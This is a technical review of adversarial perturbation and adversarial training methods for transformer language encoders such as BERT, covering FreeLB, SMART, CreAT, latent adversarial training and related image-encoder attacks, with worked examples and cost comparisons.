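# Adversarial perturbations of embeddings and hidden states in transformer language models

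## Encoders, task heads and perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine learning model, chosen to make the model's output as wrong as possible. The best-known examples come from images, where a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct classification into an incorrect one. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so researchers who study language models often add a small vector to the model's internal representation of the words, either to the word embeddings at the input or to the hidden states in later layers. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, were by their own account the first to improve a text model this way. They used recurrent networks, and others soon applied the idea to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

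Most of this work aims to improve models rather than attack them. Training on perturbed examples often makes a model more accurate on ordinary text, though not on every task, and researchers disagree about why. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*: the usual perturbations cause errors in the small final part of the model but, on some tasks, barely disturb the much larger part that builds a representation of the text. Judging that claim requires knowing what the two parts are and how a perturbation reaches them.

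### One sentence through BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model that many of these experiments use. BERT first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. For example, the phrase "a smile on your face", from a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, becomes five tokens because each word is common enough to have its own. BERT also adds a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end, which makes seven.

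Each token then becomes a vector, its embedding. BERT forms this vector by adding three others, one for the token, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text (some tasks supply a pair). In the smaller version of BERT the vector has 768 entries, so the phrase becomes a table of 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers.

Twelve transformer layers rework this table in turn. Within a layer, self-attention lets each token draw on all the others. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets a weight, and the weighted sum of the values goes into the token's new vector:

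softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The vectors that leave a layer are its hidden states, and the hidden states after the twelfth layer are the contextualized representation. By this point, the vector for "face" differs from the one the same word would get in "a slap in the face". This stack of layers is the encoder.

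What remains is to turn seven vectors into an answer, and this is the work of the task head. For sentence classification BERT's head takes only the final vector of the classification token, C, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W with one row per label, and applies a softmax:

probabilities = softmax(CWᵀ)

With two labels, W has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million parameters in the whole model. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "positive", the correct label. The task loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.05. If a perturbation lowers the probability to 0.60, the loss rises to about 0.51.

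The encoder is trained in both pre-training and fine-tuning, while the task head is trained only in fine-tuning. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid words in unlabelled text, some 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and trained the model to restore them. About 15% of the tokens served as targets. They also trained the model to predict whether one passage actually followed another. Pre-training took four days on specialised hardware. In fine-tuning, a researcher replaces the word-guessing head with a new one that has fresh weights, then trains the model on labelled examples of a single task, which takes about an hour. Fine-tuning must update the encoder as well because, as the BERT team notes, the vector C does not meaningfully represent a sentence until fine-tuning has adapted it. Still, only the encoder passes from one task to the next, so any robustness in the head is lost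 when the head is replaced.

### Why researchers perturb vectors

A standard attack on an image classifier uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The attack moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, producing an adversarial image. This method fails on words because a network receives each word as an entry in a list, which can be written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Miyato and colleagues pointed out that the set of such vectors does not allow infinitesimal changes. One can swap whole words instead, but the original label may no longer be correct. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, considered it unclear how to make such swaps safely without people checking the results, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

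Embeddings are continuous, so the gradient method works on them. The perturbation δ has the same shape as the embeddings x, and the model runs on x + δ instead of x. Zhu and colleagues add δ only to the word-piece vectors, not to the position or segment vectors.

The perturbed embedding x + δ usually corresponds to no text. A point near the embedding of "smile" is not the embedding of any other word, so a user who can only type cannot put it into the model. (Someone who runs the model on their own machine could insert it, but could just as well edit the weights.) For this reason, Miyato and colleagues offered their method only as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and not as a defence. Perturbed hidden states deeper in the network usually correspond to no text either. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure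 Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, state that they are not defending against an attacker with access to the hidden states. They note that real inputs cannot produce every hidden state and see this as an advantage, because training on states that no known input reaches might cover failures nobody has yet found an input for.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. With θ for the model's parameters, L for the loss, and x and y for an example and its label, the problem is

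min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the worst δ while the model is held fixed. The outer minimization trains the model so that even the worst δ does little harm. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate the solution with a few gradient steps, most often using projected gradient descent (PGD), which pulls δ back inside its limits after every step.

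Those limits are the norm bound. Without one, the attack could replace the sentence with anything. Work on text commonly uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in δ, and requires ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Wu and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for fine-tuning. This allows each number to move by about 0.0014 if the perturbation is spread evenly over the 5,376 numbers of the example phrase, or by about 0.0036 if it is spread evenly over a single token. The attack can divide the perturbation among the numbers in any way. The effect of a given bound also depends on the size of the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues noticed that a model could make any allowed δ negligible by learning very large embeddings, so they normalized the embeddings.

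If the inner maximum of the min-max objective is small for an example, then in principle no allowed perturbation of that example can fool the model. For text, a bound tight enough to preserve meaning also excludes most word substitutions, so a model can be stable within the bound and still fail when someone replaces "smile" with "grin". Zhu and colleagues call their attack "strictly stronger" than one that edits text because it can reach points in embedding space that no word occupies. This is true of the kinds of change the attack can make, but the bound still limits their size.

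Interest in adversarial training for text models has come from the start from its potential to improve results on clean text. Zhu and colleagues noted that researchers had seen this improvement in language models, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers tends to reduce accuracy on clean images, by as much as 15% on ImageNet, a large photo collection.

### Where δ enters and what it is meant to change

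The designer of such an attack chooses a site, the point in the network where δ enters, and an objective, the quantity that δ should increase or decrease. Method names tend not to distinguish these two choices clearly.

The commonest objective is the task loss, which requires the correct label. "Virtual" adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues also applied to text, does without the label and compares the model's output before and after the perturbation. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a clean distribution p and a perturbed distribution q is the sum over labels of p · log(p/q). It is zero when the two agree. In the example above, a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 gives a divergence of about 0.33. On sentences the model already classifies correctly, the two objectives pull in much the same direction. They part ways where the model is wrong: an attack on the task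 loss drives it further from the right label, while an attack on the output distribution drives it away from its own answer, possibly towards the right one. (Some papers write the task loss itself as a KL divergence, from the true label to the prediction. With a single correct label this is the same number as the negative logarithm.)

Both of these objectives look only at what comes out of the head. A representation-driven attack looks at what comes out of the encoder, and Wu and colleagues measure the displacement there by cosine similarity:

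S(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Length doesn't affect it, so a perturbation that doubled a hidden state without changing its direction would leave the similarity at 1. Their method, CreAT, searches for a δ that both raises the task loss and lowers this similarity. They also tested a version with the similarity term alone.

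FreeLB (Zhu et al.) and CreAT both perturb the embeddings, but CreAT does so to change the hidden states twelve layers later. Latent adversarial training (LAT), as Casper et al. practise it, adds δ to the hidden states of a chosen layer to change the output, with the task loss as its target. "An attack on the representation" could describe either CreAT or LAT.

A third site for perturbations is attention. Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, add a perturbation to the attention scores just before the softmax and choose it to raise the task loss. They tested this on recurrent networks and left transformers to future work. A follow-up, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021), replaces the task loss with the virtual objective, so the method can also train on unlabelled text. For transformers, Wu, Ding and colleagues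 (2022), in *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, train a mask that blocks attention between selected pairs of tokens to change the output distribution as much as possible. A penalty on the number of masked pairs replaces the norm bound. In their example, "A smile on your face", the mask stops the token "on" from attending to "smile", which is enough by itself to reveal the positive label, and "on" attends heavily to "your" instead.

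| Site of the perturbation | Objective: task loss | Objective: output distribution | Objective: representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | FreeLB | Virtual adversarial training | CreAT, similarity term only |
| Hidden layer | LAT | – | – |
| Attention | Attention AT (adversarial training for attention) | Adversarial Self-Attention | – |

The full CreAT attack straddles the first and last columns of the top row.

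### "Encoder-side" and "decoder-side"

The words "encoder" and "decoder" cause the same confusion between where a perturbation is applied and what it disrupts. Wu and colleagues (2023) call the task head the decoder, even when it is one linear layer. When they write that an attack fools the decoder and has little effect on the encoder, they are describing which part of the model the perturbation disrupts. The perturbation is always applied to the embeddings.

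A translation model has a decoder in a fuller sense, a second stack of layers that writes the output sentence word by word and takes the words written so far as input. It therefore has two sets of embeddings. The method in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation* (Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono, 2019) can add δ to the embeddings of the source sentence, the preceding target words, or both. The paper uses "encoder-side" and "decoder-side" to refer to this choice. Everything Wu and colleagues did would count as encoder-side in this usage. A result about decoder-side perturbation in translation is therefore not direct evidence of whether an attack on BERT fools only the head.

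Devlin and colleagues mention a third usage in a footnote. A transformer in which each token can draw only on the tokens to its left, as in the GPT models, is often called a "Transformer decoder" because it can generate text.

### The benchmarks

A handful of public test sets recur in the experiments.

- GLUE: nine English language-understanding tasks, often reported as one average score.
- MNLI (part of GLUE): given two sentences, decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.
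- SST-2 (part of GLUE): decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- HellaSwag: pick the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, as a test of common sense.
- DREAM: answer a question about a dialogue by choosing among three candidates.
- ANLI: the same decision as in MNLI, on examples that people wrote over three rounds specifically to fool a model.
- AdvGLUE: examples from five GLUE tasks with words or whole sentences altered, some of them by hand, to mislead a model.

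ANLI and AdvGLUE consist of real text, so a gain on either is evidence that training on perturbed vectors also helps models handle difficult text that a person could type.

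## Computing embedding perturbations from the model's output

### One gradient step

Finding the worst δ for a fixed model is easy if the loss is a linear function of δ. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the clean embeddings. A small δ then changes the loss by about g · δ, and among all vectors of length ε this product is largest for the one that points in the same direction as g:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

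Miyato and colleagues brought this formula to text. One forward and one backward pass through the network give g. A second forward pass runs the model on x + δ, and training then lowers the sum of the clean and perturbed losses. The weight update treats δ as a fixed vector, although changing the weights would also change the worst-case δ.

The formula depends on the norm. If the limit is instead that no single number may move by more than ε, the best δ is ε · sign(g), which moves every number by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method, which was developed for images. With g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives (0.06, 0.08) and the sign method gives (0.1, 0.1). The difference in length grows with the number of dimensions. BERT represents "a smile on your face" with 5,376 numbers, so a sign perturbation with ε = 0.1 has a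 length of 0.1 × √5,376, or about 7.3, which is 73 times the length of a perturbation from the first formula. Two papers that both report ε = 0.1 may therefore be describing very different attacks if they use different norms.

Adversarial training differs from training on noisy examples, though Miyato and colleagues say the two are commonly thought to be the same. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly changes the loss. For the example phrase, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.01 in magnitude. To first order, a random vector of length ε therefore changes the loss by about 1% as much as the adversarial one, and is equally likely to raise or lower it.

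An ε of 5 worked well on IMDB film reviews, which is small relative to the size of the embeddings. They had normalized the embeddings so that each entry has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training text. An average review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, so its embeddings together have a norm of about 247, and the perturbation is 2% of that.

The step from recurrent networks to transformers needed no new mathematics. Meng, Devasier and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims*, applied the one-step method to BERT to find statements worth fact-checking. Unlike FreeLB, they add δ to the sum of the token, segment and position embeddings. (They describe themselves as the first to do this with a transformer, but the FreeLB preprint is older.)

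### Doing without the label

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, worked out how to attack the virtual objective, which needs no label. The attack looks for the δ that maximizes

D(δ) = KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

where p(x) is the model's output distribution for x. On IMDB, doing without labels added 50,000 reviews to the 25,000 labelled ones.

The one-step formula fails here. D is zero at δ = 0 and can never be negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. A gradient of zero has no direction to follow. What remains is the curvature around the minimum:

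D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D. The best δ of a given length points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which D curves most. Computing eigenvectors directly is too slow because the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of input dimensions.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues use power iteration instead. They draw a random vector d of length 1, multiply it by H, scale the result back to length 1, and repeat if necessary. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction of greatest curvature. Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and d starts at (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by H gives (2.4, 0.8), which scales back to about (0.95, 0.32). This reduces the angle between d and the first axis from 53° to 18° and raises the curvature along d from 2.08 to 3.7, close to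 the maximum of 4.

Nobody has to write down H to do this. The product Hd is approximately the gradient of D at a point very close to zero, ξd, divided by ξ, and the rescaling makes the division unnecessary. With a single iteration the method comes down to this: move a tiny random distance away from the minimum (ξ was 10⁻⁶ in the experiments), compute the gradient there, and scale it to length ε. The result has the same form as the one-step formula:

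δ = ε · g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of D at ξd

The pseudocode omits the ε, but the equation in the main text includes it. On the image benchmarks, iterations beyond the first brought no substantial gain. With no iterations, δ is a random vector of length ε. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues call this version random perturbation training and use it as a control.

The word "virtual" has since acquired a second meaning. Li and Qiu (2021), in *TAVAT*, call their examples virtual because the perturbed embeddings match no real text, and they note that this differs from the earlier usage. Their attack raises the ordinary task loss, computed with the correct label.

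### Several steps with projection

A one-step attack trusts the gradient at the starting point over the whole distance ε. If the loss surface bends, the gradient further out may point elsewhere, and it helps to take several steps and measure the gradient again before each. The steps can carry δ outside its bound, hence the projection in PGD. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use for text, with step size α, the rule is

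δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖ )

where gₜ is the gradient at x + δₜ and Π is the projection. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, spell out the projection: it leaves δ alone if its length is at most ε and otherwise multiplies it by ε / ‖δ‖. (Despite the name, the attack climbs. It is gradient descent on the negative of the loss.)

Take an input of only two numbers, with ε = α = 0.1 and a start at δ = (0, 0).

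1. The first gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 and multiplying by 0.1 gives a step of (0.06, 0.08). Its length is exactly 0.1, so δ sits on the edge of the allowed region and the projection changes nothing.
2. At the new point the gradient is (4, −3), also of length 5. The step is (0.08, −0.06), which takes δ to (0.14, 0.02).
3. That vector has a length of about 0.141, which is too long. The projection multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.141, or 0.707, and δ ends at about (0.099, 0.014).

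To first order, the first step raises the loss by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the second raises it by about 0.35, instead of 0.5, because of the projection. Each step divides the gradient by its length, so before projection every step is equally long, even where the loss is almost flat. A gradient of (0.003, 0.004) would have produced the same first step as (3, 4).

Mądry and colleagues, who worked on images, used the sign of the gradient in each step. They also tested whether PGD gets stuck in poor local maxima. For each of several images, they started it from 100,000 random points and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were all close together. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

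Ebrahimi and colleagues note that most researchers who work on text run PGD for only one step or a few, because they want a regularizer rather than a defence. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 20 steps, each a fifth of ε long, and found that this beat a single step in most of their experiments. In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) prefer few steps because an attack that is too strong can hurt accuracy on clean text.

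### FreeLB: using every gradient

PGD training takes K steps to find δ, then uses one more pass to compute the weight update at the final δ. Each of the K backward passes could also produce the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights with almost no extra computation, but PGD does not use these gradients.

FreeLB keeps these gradients. For each batch of examples, the procedure is as follows.

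1. Draw a random starting δ₀. Each entry is uniform between −ε and ε, divided by the square root of the number of entries, so that the whole vector stays within the bound.
2. Run the model on x + δ₀. The backward pass yields two gradients, one for the weights and one for δ.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total, and use the other gradient to take a PGD step to δ₁.
4. Repeat until there have been K passes, then update the weights once with the total.

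FreeLB trains the model on a batch K times as large, containing each sentence at the points x + δ₀ to x + δₖ₋₁. The last ascent step, to δₖ, has no effect on training. With K = 1, FreeLB therefore perturbs the embeddings only with random noise, since the first pass comes before any ascent.

Two earlier methods for images also reused gradients. FreeAT updates the weights after every ascent step, which saves more time but causes what Zhu and colleagues call a stale gradient problem. Each step on δ uses a gradient computed with the weights before their latest update, and each weight update uses a gradient computed with the previous δ. YOPO accumulates weight gradients as FreeLB does, but takes extra steps on δ while holding the gradient at the first layer constant. Zhu and colleagues argue that with a linear first layer, this is the same as taking a larger step.

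Dropout, a standard regularizer, causes a problem specific to fine-tuning because it switches off a random selection of units on every pass. If the selection changes between steps, each step attacks a slightly different network, and a δ that harms one may not harm the next. FreeLB therefore keeps the selection fixed through all K passes.

### SMART: penalizing changes in the prediction

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, start from the virtual objective instead of the task loss. They minimize

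task loss + λ · max over allowed δ of [ KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) ]

where p is the clean prediction, q is the perturbed one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adding the two divergences makes the measure symmetric. For the earlier fall from 0.95 to 0.60, the second divergence is 0.56, which brings the total from 0.33 to 0.89. For tasks with a numerical answer they use the squared difference between the two outputs.

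This objective also has zero gradient at δ = 0, so SMART likewise adds a little random noise first. The attack takes one step and may change each entry of the embedding by at most 10⁻⁵. Before projection, the entry with the largest gradient moves by 10⁻³, a hundred times the limit, so the projection cuts back every entry whose gradient is more than about 1% of the largest. In practice, this makes the attack close to the sign method.

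SMART's second component is a proximal term, which penalizes each update according to how far it changes the model. The measure is again the symmetric divergence, now between the new model's predictions and those of a running average of earlier models on the same clean text. Training starts from the pre-trained weights, and Jiang and colleagues intend the term to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. Any gain from full SMART may therefore come from the attack, the proximal term, or both.

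### SiFT: perturbing normalized embeddings

A perturbation of length 0.1 is 10% of an embedding of length 1, but only 2% of one of length 5. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a successor to BERT, reports that embedding lengths vary more in larger models and that this makes adversarial training unstable. Its remedy, Scale-invariant Fine-Tuning (SiFT), normalizes the word embeddings before perturbing them.

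Miyato and colleagues had also normalized embeddings, but for a different reason and with a mean and variance computed for each vector entry across the vocabulary. He and colleagues give no formula for their normalization. They say it was inspired by layer normalization, which rescales each vector by its own mean and spread, but they call the results "stochastic vectors", a term that usually means vectors with non-negative entries that add up to 1. They applied SiFT only to their largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and only on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. They wrote that normalization helped substantially and left a fuller study to later work.

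### TAVAT: a perturbation for each token

Li and Qiu raised two objections to FreeLB. It starts from a random perturbation, even though the same tokens recur across sentences, often with similar gradients. It also applies a single bound to the whole sequence, which does not distinguish tokens that matter for the task from those that don't.

Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training (TAVAT) computes a perturbation δ as FreeLB does, adds a second perturbation, η, and runs the model on x + δ + η. To initialize η, it stores one vector for each vocabulary entry. When "smile" appears in a batch, its part of η starts from the stored vector for "smile", and after K steps TAVAT replaces that vector with the updated one. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and each vector has 768 numbers, so TAVAT stores about 23 million numbers.

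Each step updates the perturbation ηᵢ of token i as follows:

ηᵢ ← nᵢ · ( ηᵢ + α · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖ ), with nᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / maxⱼ ‖ηⱼ‖

A projection then brings the whole of η back within ε. The factor nᵢ is 1 for the token with the longest perturbation and smaller for the rest. If two tokens have perturbations of lengths 0.04 and 0.08, the first perturbation gets a factor of 0.5 and shrinks relative to the second.

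Li and Qiu say that this allows larger perturbations on tokens with larger gradients. But the algorithm as printed divides each token's gradient by its norm, which removes the effect of the gradient's size, and nᵢ depends on the current norm of the token's perturbation. That norm grows when successive gradients point in similar directions, whether or not the gradients are large. The combined perturbation can also have a norm of up to 2ε, because δ and η are each bounded by ε, so a comparison with FreeLB at equal ε doesn't hold the strength of the attack constant.

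### What the methods cost

Compute is usually measured in forward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as long, so an ordinary training update takes about as long as three forward passes. The table lists the passes for each method, where K is the number of gradient steps (for FreeLB and TAVAT, the number of passes).

| Method | Forward and backward passes, each | Units at K = 1 | Units at K = 3 |
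|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One-step method | 2 | 6 | – |
| Virtual adversarial training | K + 2 | 9 | 15 |
| PGD | K + 1 | 6 | 12 |
| FreeLB, TAVAT | K | 3 | 9 |
| SMART | K + 1 or K + 2 | 6 or 9 | 12 or 15 |

"Free" in FreeLB refers to the recycled gradients. With K = 3, training still takes three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

SMART has two entries because the sources count its passes differently. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) count K + 1 forward and K + 1 backward passes in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, which proposes a noise-based method that needs less computation. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues count K + 2 backward passes for a loss of the same type: K to find δ, one for the penalty and one for the task loss. The higher count seems closer to the actual computation, since the gradient has to flow back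 through both the clean and the perturbed run. Neither count includes the proximal term, which needs another forward pass through the averaged model.

All the methods above treat δ as a constant when they update the weights. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that tracking how δ depends on the weights takes a lot of computation and makes the gradient noisier. Zuo and colleagues instead differentiate back through the steps that produced δ, so that the update accounts for how the perturbation will change with the weights. The most computationally demanding operation is a Hessian-vector product, which takes two additional backward passes.

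### Use in 2025 and 2026

These methods date from 2016 to 2021, and researchers still use them with few changes, often in their simplest form. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses the one-step formula with ε = 0.01. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), on Bengali hate speech, uses the sign method with ε = 0.1 in every other pass through the training data. The team chose the sign method because it halved training time compared with PGD in preliminary trials. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) combines the sign method, at ε = 10⁻⁴, with techniques such as LoRA, which freeze the pre-trained weights and train a small number of added ones. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses FreeLB as a baseline defence, with K = 3, ε between 0.15 and 0.6, and α between 0.025 and 0.15.

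There seems to be no agreement on how large a perturbation should be. For a seven-token phrase with 768 numbers per token, the sign method produces a perturbation of length about 7.3 in the Bengali system and 0.007 in *Small Data, Big Noise*, while the phishing classifier uses 0.01. In the FreeLB baseline, the bound ε may not matter much. A random start has a length of about 0.58ε, and with α = 0.025 the two steps that affect training add at most 0.05, so δ never reaches the bound and ε mainly sets the amount of initial noise.

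Training on one-step perturbations can also fail outright. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that this happened on Jigsaw, a collection of toxic online comments. BERT's performance fell from 42.7% to 10.9% between the third and fourth passes through the data, and the performance of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained version of BERT, collapsed right after the first pass. The paper attributes this to a few attention heads that dominated the gradient and that the model came to rely on too heavily.

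Most of the recent revisions aim to reduce computation. Chen, Lv and Su (2025), in *RanAT4BIE*, compared the one-step method, PGD, FreeLB and the adversarial part of SMART on PubMedBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text, and found that none was consistently best across six datasets. They then attacked each batch with probability one half, and average scores stayed within half a point of those from attacking every batch. They report a saving of up to 50%, but their formulas give 25% for the one-step method and 37.5% for PGD with three steps, approaching 50% only as the number of steps becomes very large.

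In other cases, researchers have abandoned the attack because of the computation it requires. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging logical arguments regardless of their content. Its developers used FreeLB on a smaller model, where it scored exactly the same as a simpler penalty based on KL divergence. When they moved to a larger model, they kept the penalty and dropped FreeLB.

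Some work on newer encoders perturbs the text itself instead of its embeddings. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, to detect AI-generated text using pairs of original passages and versions with edited characters and words. The detector remained weak against synonym replacement and mixtures of several word-level edits.

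## Attacks aimed at or inserted into hidden states

The attacks in the previous section all add δ to the embeddings and choose it by its effect on the model's answer. CreAT also takes the encoder's output into account, and latent adversarial training adds δ deeper in the network.

### CreAT's objective

Let h(x) be the contextualized representation of a clean input x, and S the cosine similarity. Wu and colleagues look for the δ that solves

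max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ D(x + δ) − τ · S( h(x), h(x + δ) ) ]

Here D is the task loss, written as a KL divergence, and τ weights the similarity term. With τ = 0, the formula becomes the ordinary attack on the task loss, which Wu and colleagues use as their baseline.

The two terms can favour different perturbations. Suppose one allowed δ raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.51 and leaves the similarity at 0.98, while another raises the loss to 0.40 and lowers the similarity to 0.80. An attack on the task loss alone selects the first, but CreAT selects the second if τ is above 0.11/0.18, or about 0.61. The paper gives no value for τ, so it is hard to tell how much task loss the attack gives up in practice.

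Wu and colleagues call the result a "global" worst case because it disturbs the encoder as well as the head, and they say the ordinary attack finds only a local one. The min-max problem defines the worst case differently, as the δ within the bound that has the highest task loss. An exact solution to the ordinary inner problem would be that δ, so CreAT could match its task loss but never exceed it. With only one or two gradient steps, neither attack finds the exact solution, and Wu and colleagues argue that the extra term makes a good δ easier to find.

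### The algorithm and the training loss

CreAT repeats the following steps until training converges.

1. Draw a batch of examples x with labels y.
2. Set the starting perturbation δ₀.
3. Run the model on the clean x, which gives h(x).
4. Run the model on x + δ₀, compute the gradient of the combined objective with respect to δ, and take a PGD step to δ₁. Repeat until there have been k steps.
5. Run the model on x + δₖ.
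6. Update the weights to reduce the training loss.

The training loss is a weighted average of the clean and perturbed task losses:

λ · L(x, y) + (1 − λ) · L(x + δₖ, y)

Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.5. If the clean loss is 0.05 and the perturbed loss 0.40, the training loss is 0.225.

CreAT uses the similarity S to choose δ, but S does not appear in this formula, so the weight update never directly penalizes the encoder when its output shifts. Training can therefore lower the loss either by teaching the encoder to keep its output steady or by teaching the head to give the right answer from a displaced output. Wu and colleagues expect the first, but the loss does not favour it over the second, and only a test that discards the head can distinguish them.

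Each update takes k + 2 forward passes. The clean pass supplies both the reference h(x) and the first half of the training loss. Each update also takes k + 2 backward passes, counted the same way, so with one step (k = 1) CreAT takes about three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, the same as virtual adversarial training.

CreAT⁻, Wu and colleagues' variant with only the similarity term, needs no label or task head to find δ, but the weight update still uses both.

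### Why the attack cannot start at zero

At δ = 0 the clean and perturbed representations are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its maximum, so the similarity term provides no direction for a search that starts from δ = 0, just as the virtual objective provides none at its minimum.

A short calculation shows what happens near zero. Suppose a small δ moves the representation from h to h + v, and let v⊥ be the part of v perpendicular to h. Then

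S ≈ 1 − ‖v⊥‖² / (2‖h‖²)

If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the perpendicular displacement has length 0.5, the formula gives a similarity of 1 − 0.25/50 = 0.995. Doubling the displacement to 1 gives 0.98, so the drop in similarity is four times as large. Since v is roughly proportional to δ when δ is small, the similarity falls with the square of δ's length, and its gradient grows in proportion to that length.

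The length of the initial perturbation δ₀ matters more for CreAT than for virtual adversarial training. The virtual attack can start a millionth of a unit from zero because it rescales the gradient afterwards and uses only its direction. The similarity-only variant of CreAT could do the same. Full CreAT adds the similarity gradient to the task-loss gradient before taking a step. If δ₀ is a hundred times shorter, the similarity gradient is a hundred times smaller, while the task-loss gradient stays about the same. The length of δ₀ therefore affects the balance between the two terms as much as τ does.

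Extra steps would reduce this dependence, but Wu and colleagues mostly take only one. Their step size and their bound are both 0.1, so if the step uses a normalized gradient, as in FreeLB, a single step from near zero moves δ to about the edge of the allowed region. The step's direction depends only on the gradient at δ₀. Starting from exactly zero would make CreAT identical to the ordinary attack for any value of τ, and the gradient would give the similarity-only variant no direction for its step. The pseudocode calls an initialization function that the paper does not define.

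The gradient of the similarity term at δ = 0 is exactly zero only if dropout switches off the same units in the clean and perturbed passes. Wu and colleagues fine-tune with a dropout rate of 0.1. If dropout switches off different units in the two passes, the representations already differ at δ = 0, and the similarity term has a nonzero gradient there that depends partly on which units were off.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) presents another attack on similarity. It perturbs images given to models that describe them in words, and lowers the similarity between clean and perturbed hidden states across many layers. The attack starts from near-zero random noise and takes 1,000 steps, so the starting point should matter much less than it does for CreAT.

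### Feature-distance attacks on image encoders

Attacks on pre-trained image encoders also target the representation, because the attacker has no task loss to increase. Companies publish these encoders and users attach their own heads, so an attacker can download the encoder but does not know what task it will be used for. Unlike a perturbed embedding, a perturbed image is an input an attacker can submit.

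Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, train a generator network to produce a single perturbation that works on many images. One term of the loss lowers the cosine similarity between the features of each perturbed image and those of the clean one. They found that distance alone doesn't reliably show whether the attack will work, because an image may move far and still stay within the region of its own class. Fine-tuning also shifts the boundaries between classes, so an image that had just crossed one may end up back on the correct side. They therefore add a second term that encourages changes to the image's fine texture, on which image networks rely heavily.

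The same objection applies to CreAT. A low cosine similarity shows that a sentence's representation has changed direction, but not that it has turned towards the representation of a sentence with a different meaning.

A targeted attack gives the displacement a destination. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, choose a "threat image" t and train a generator to minimize

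2 · ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖ + ‖δ‖

where E is the encoder and δ a perturbation that the generator makes separately for each image x. If the two sets of features match, any head must give x + δ the same label as t. Lei and colleagues trained the generator on one collection of small photographs, CIFAR-10, and attacked classifiers built on ten different encoders. On CIFAR-10 itself, practically every perturbed image received the threat image's label. The average was 93% on a second collection, STL10, and 61% on a third, ANIMALS10.

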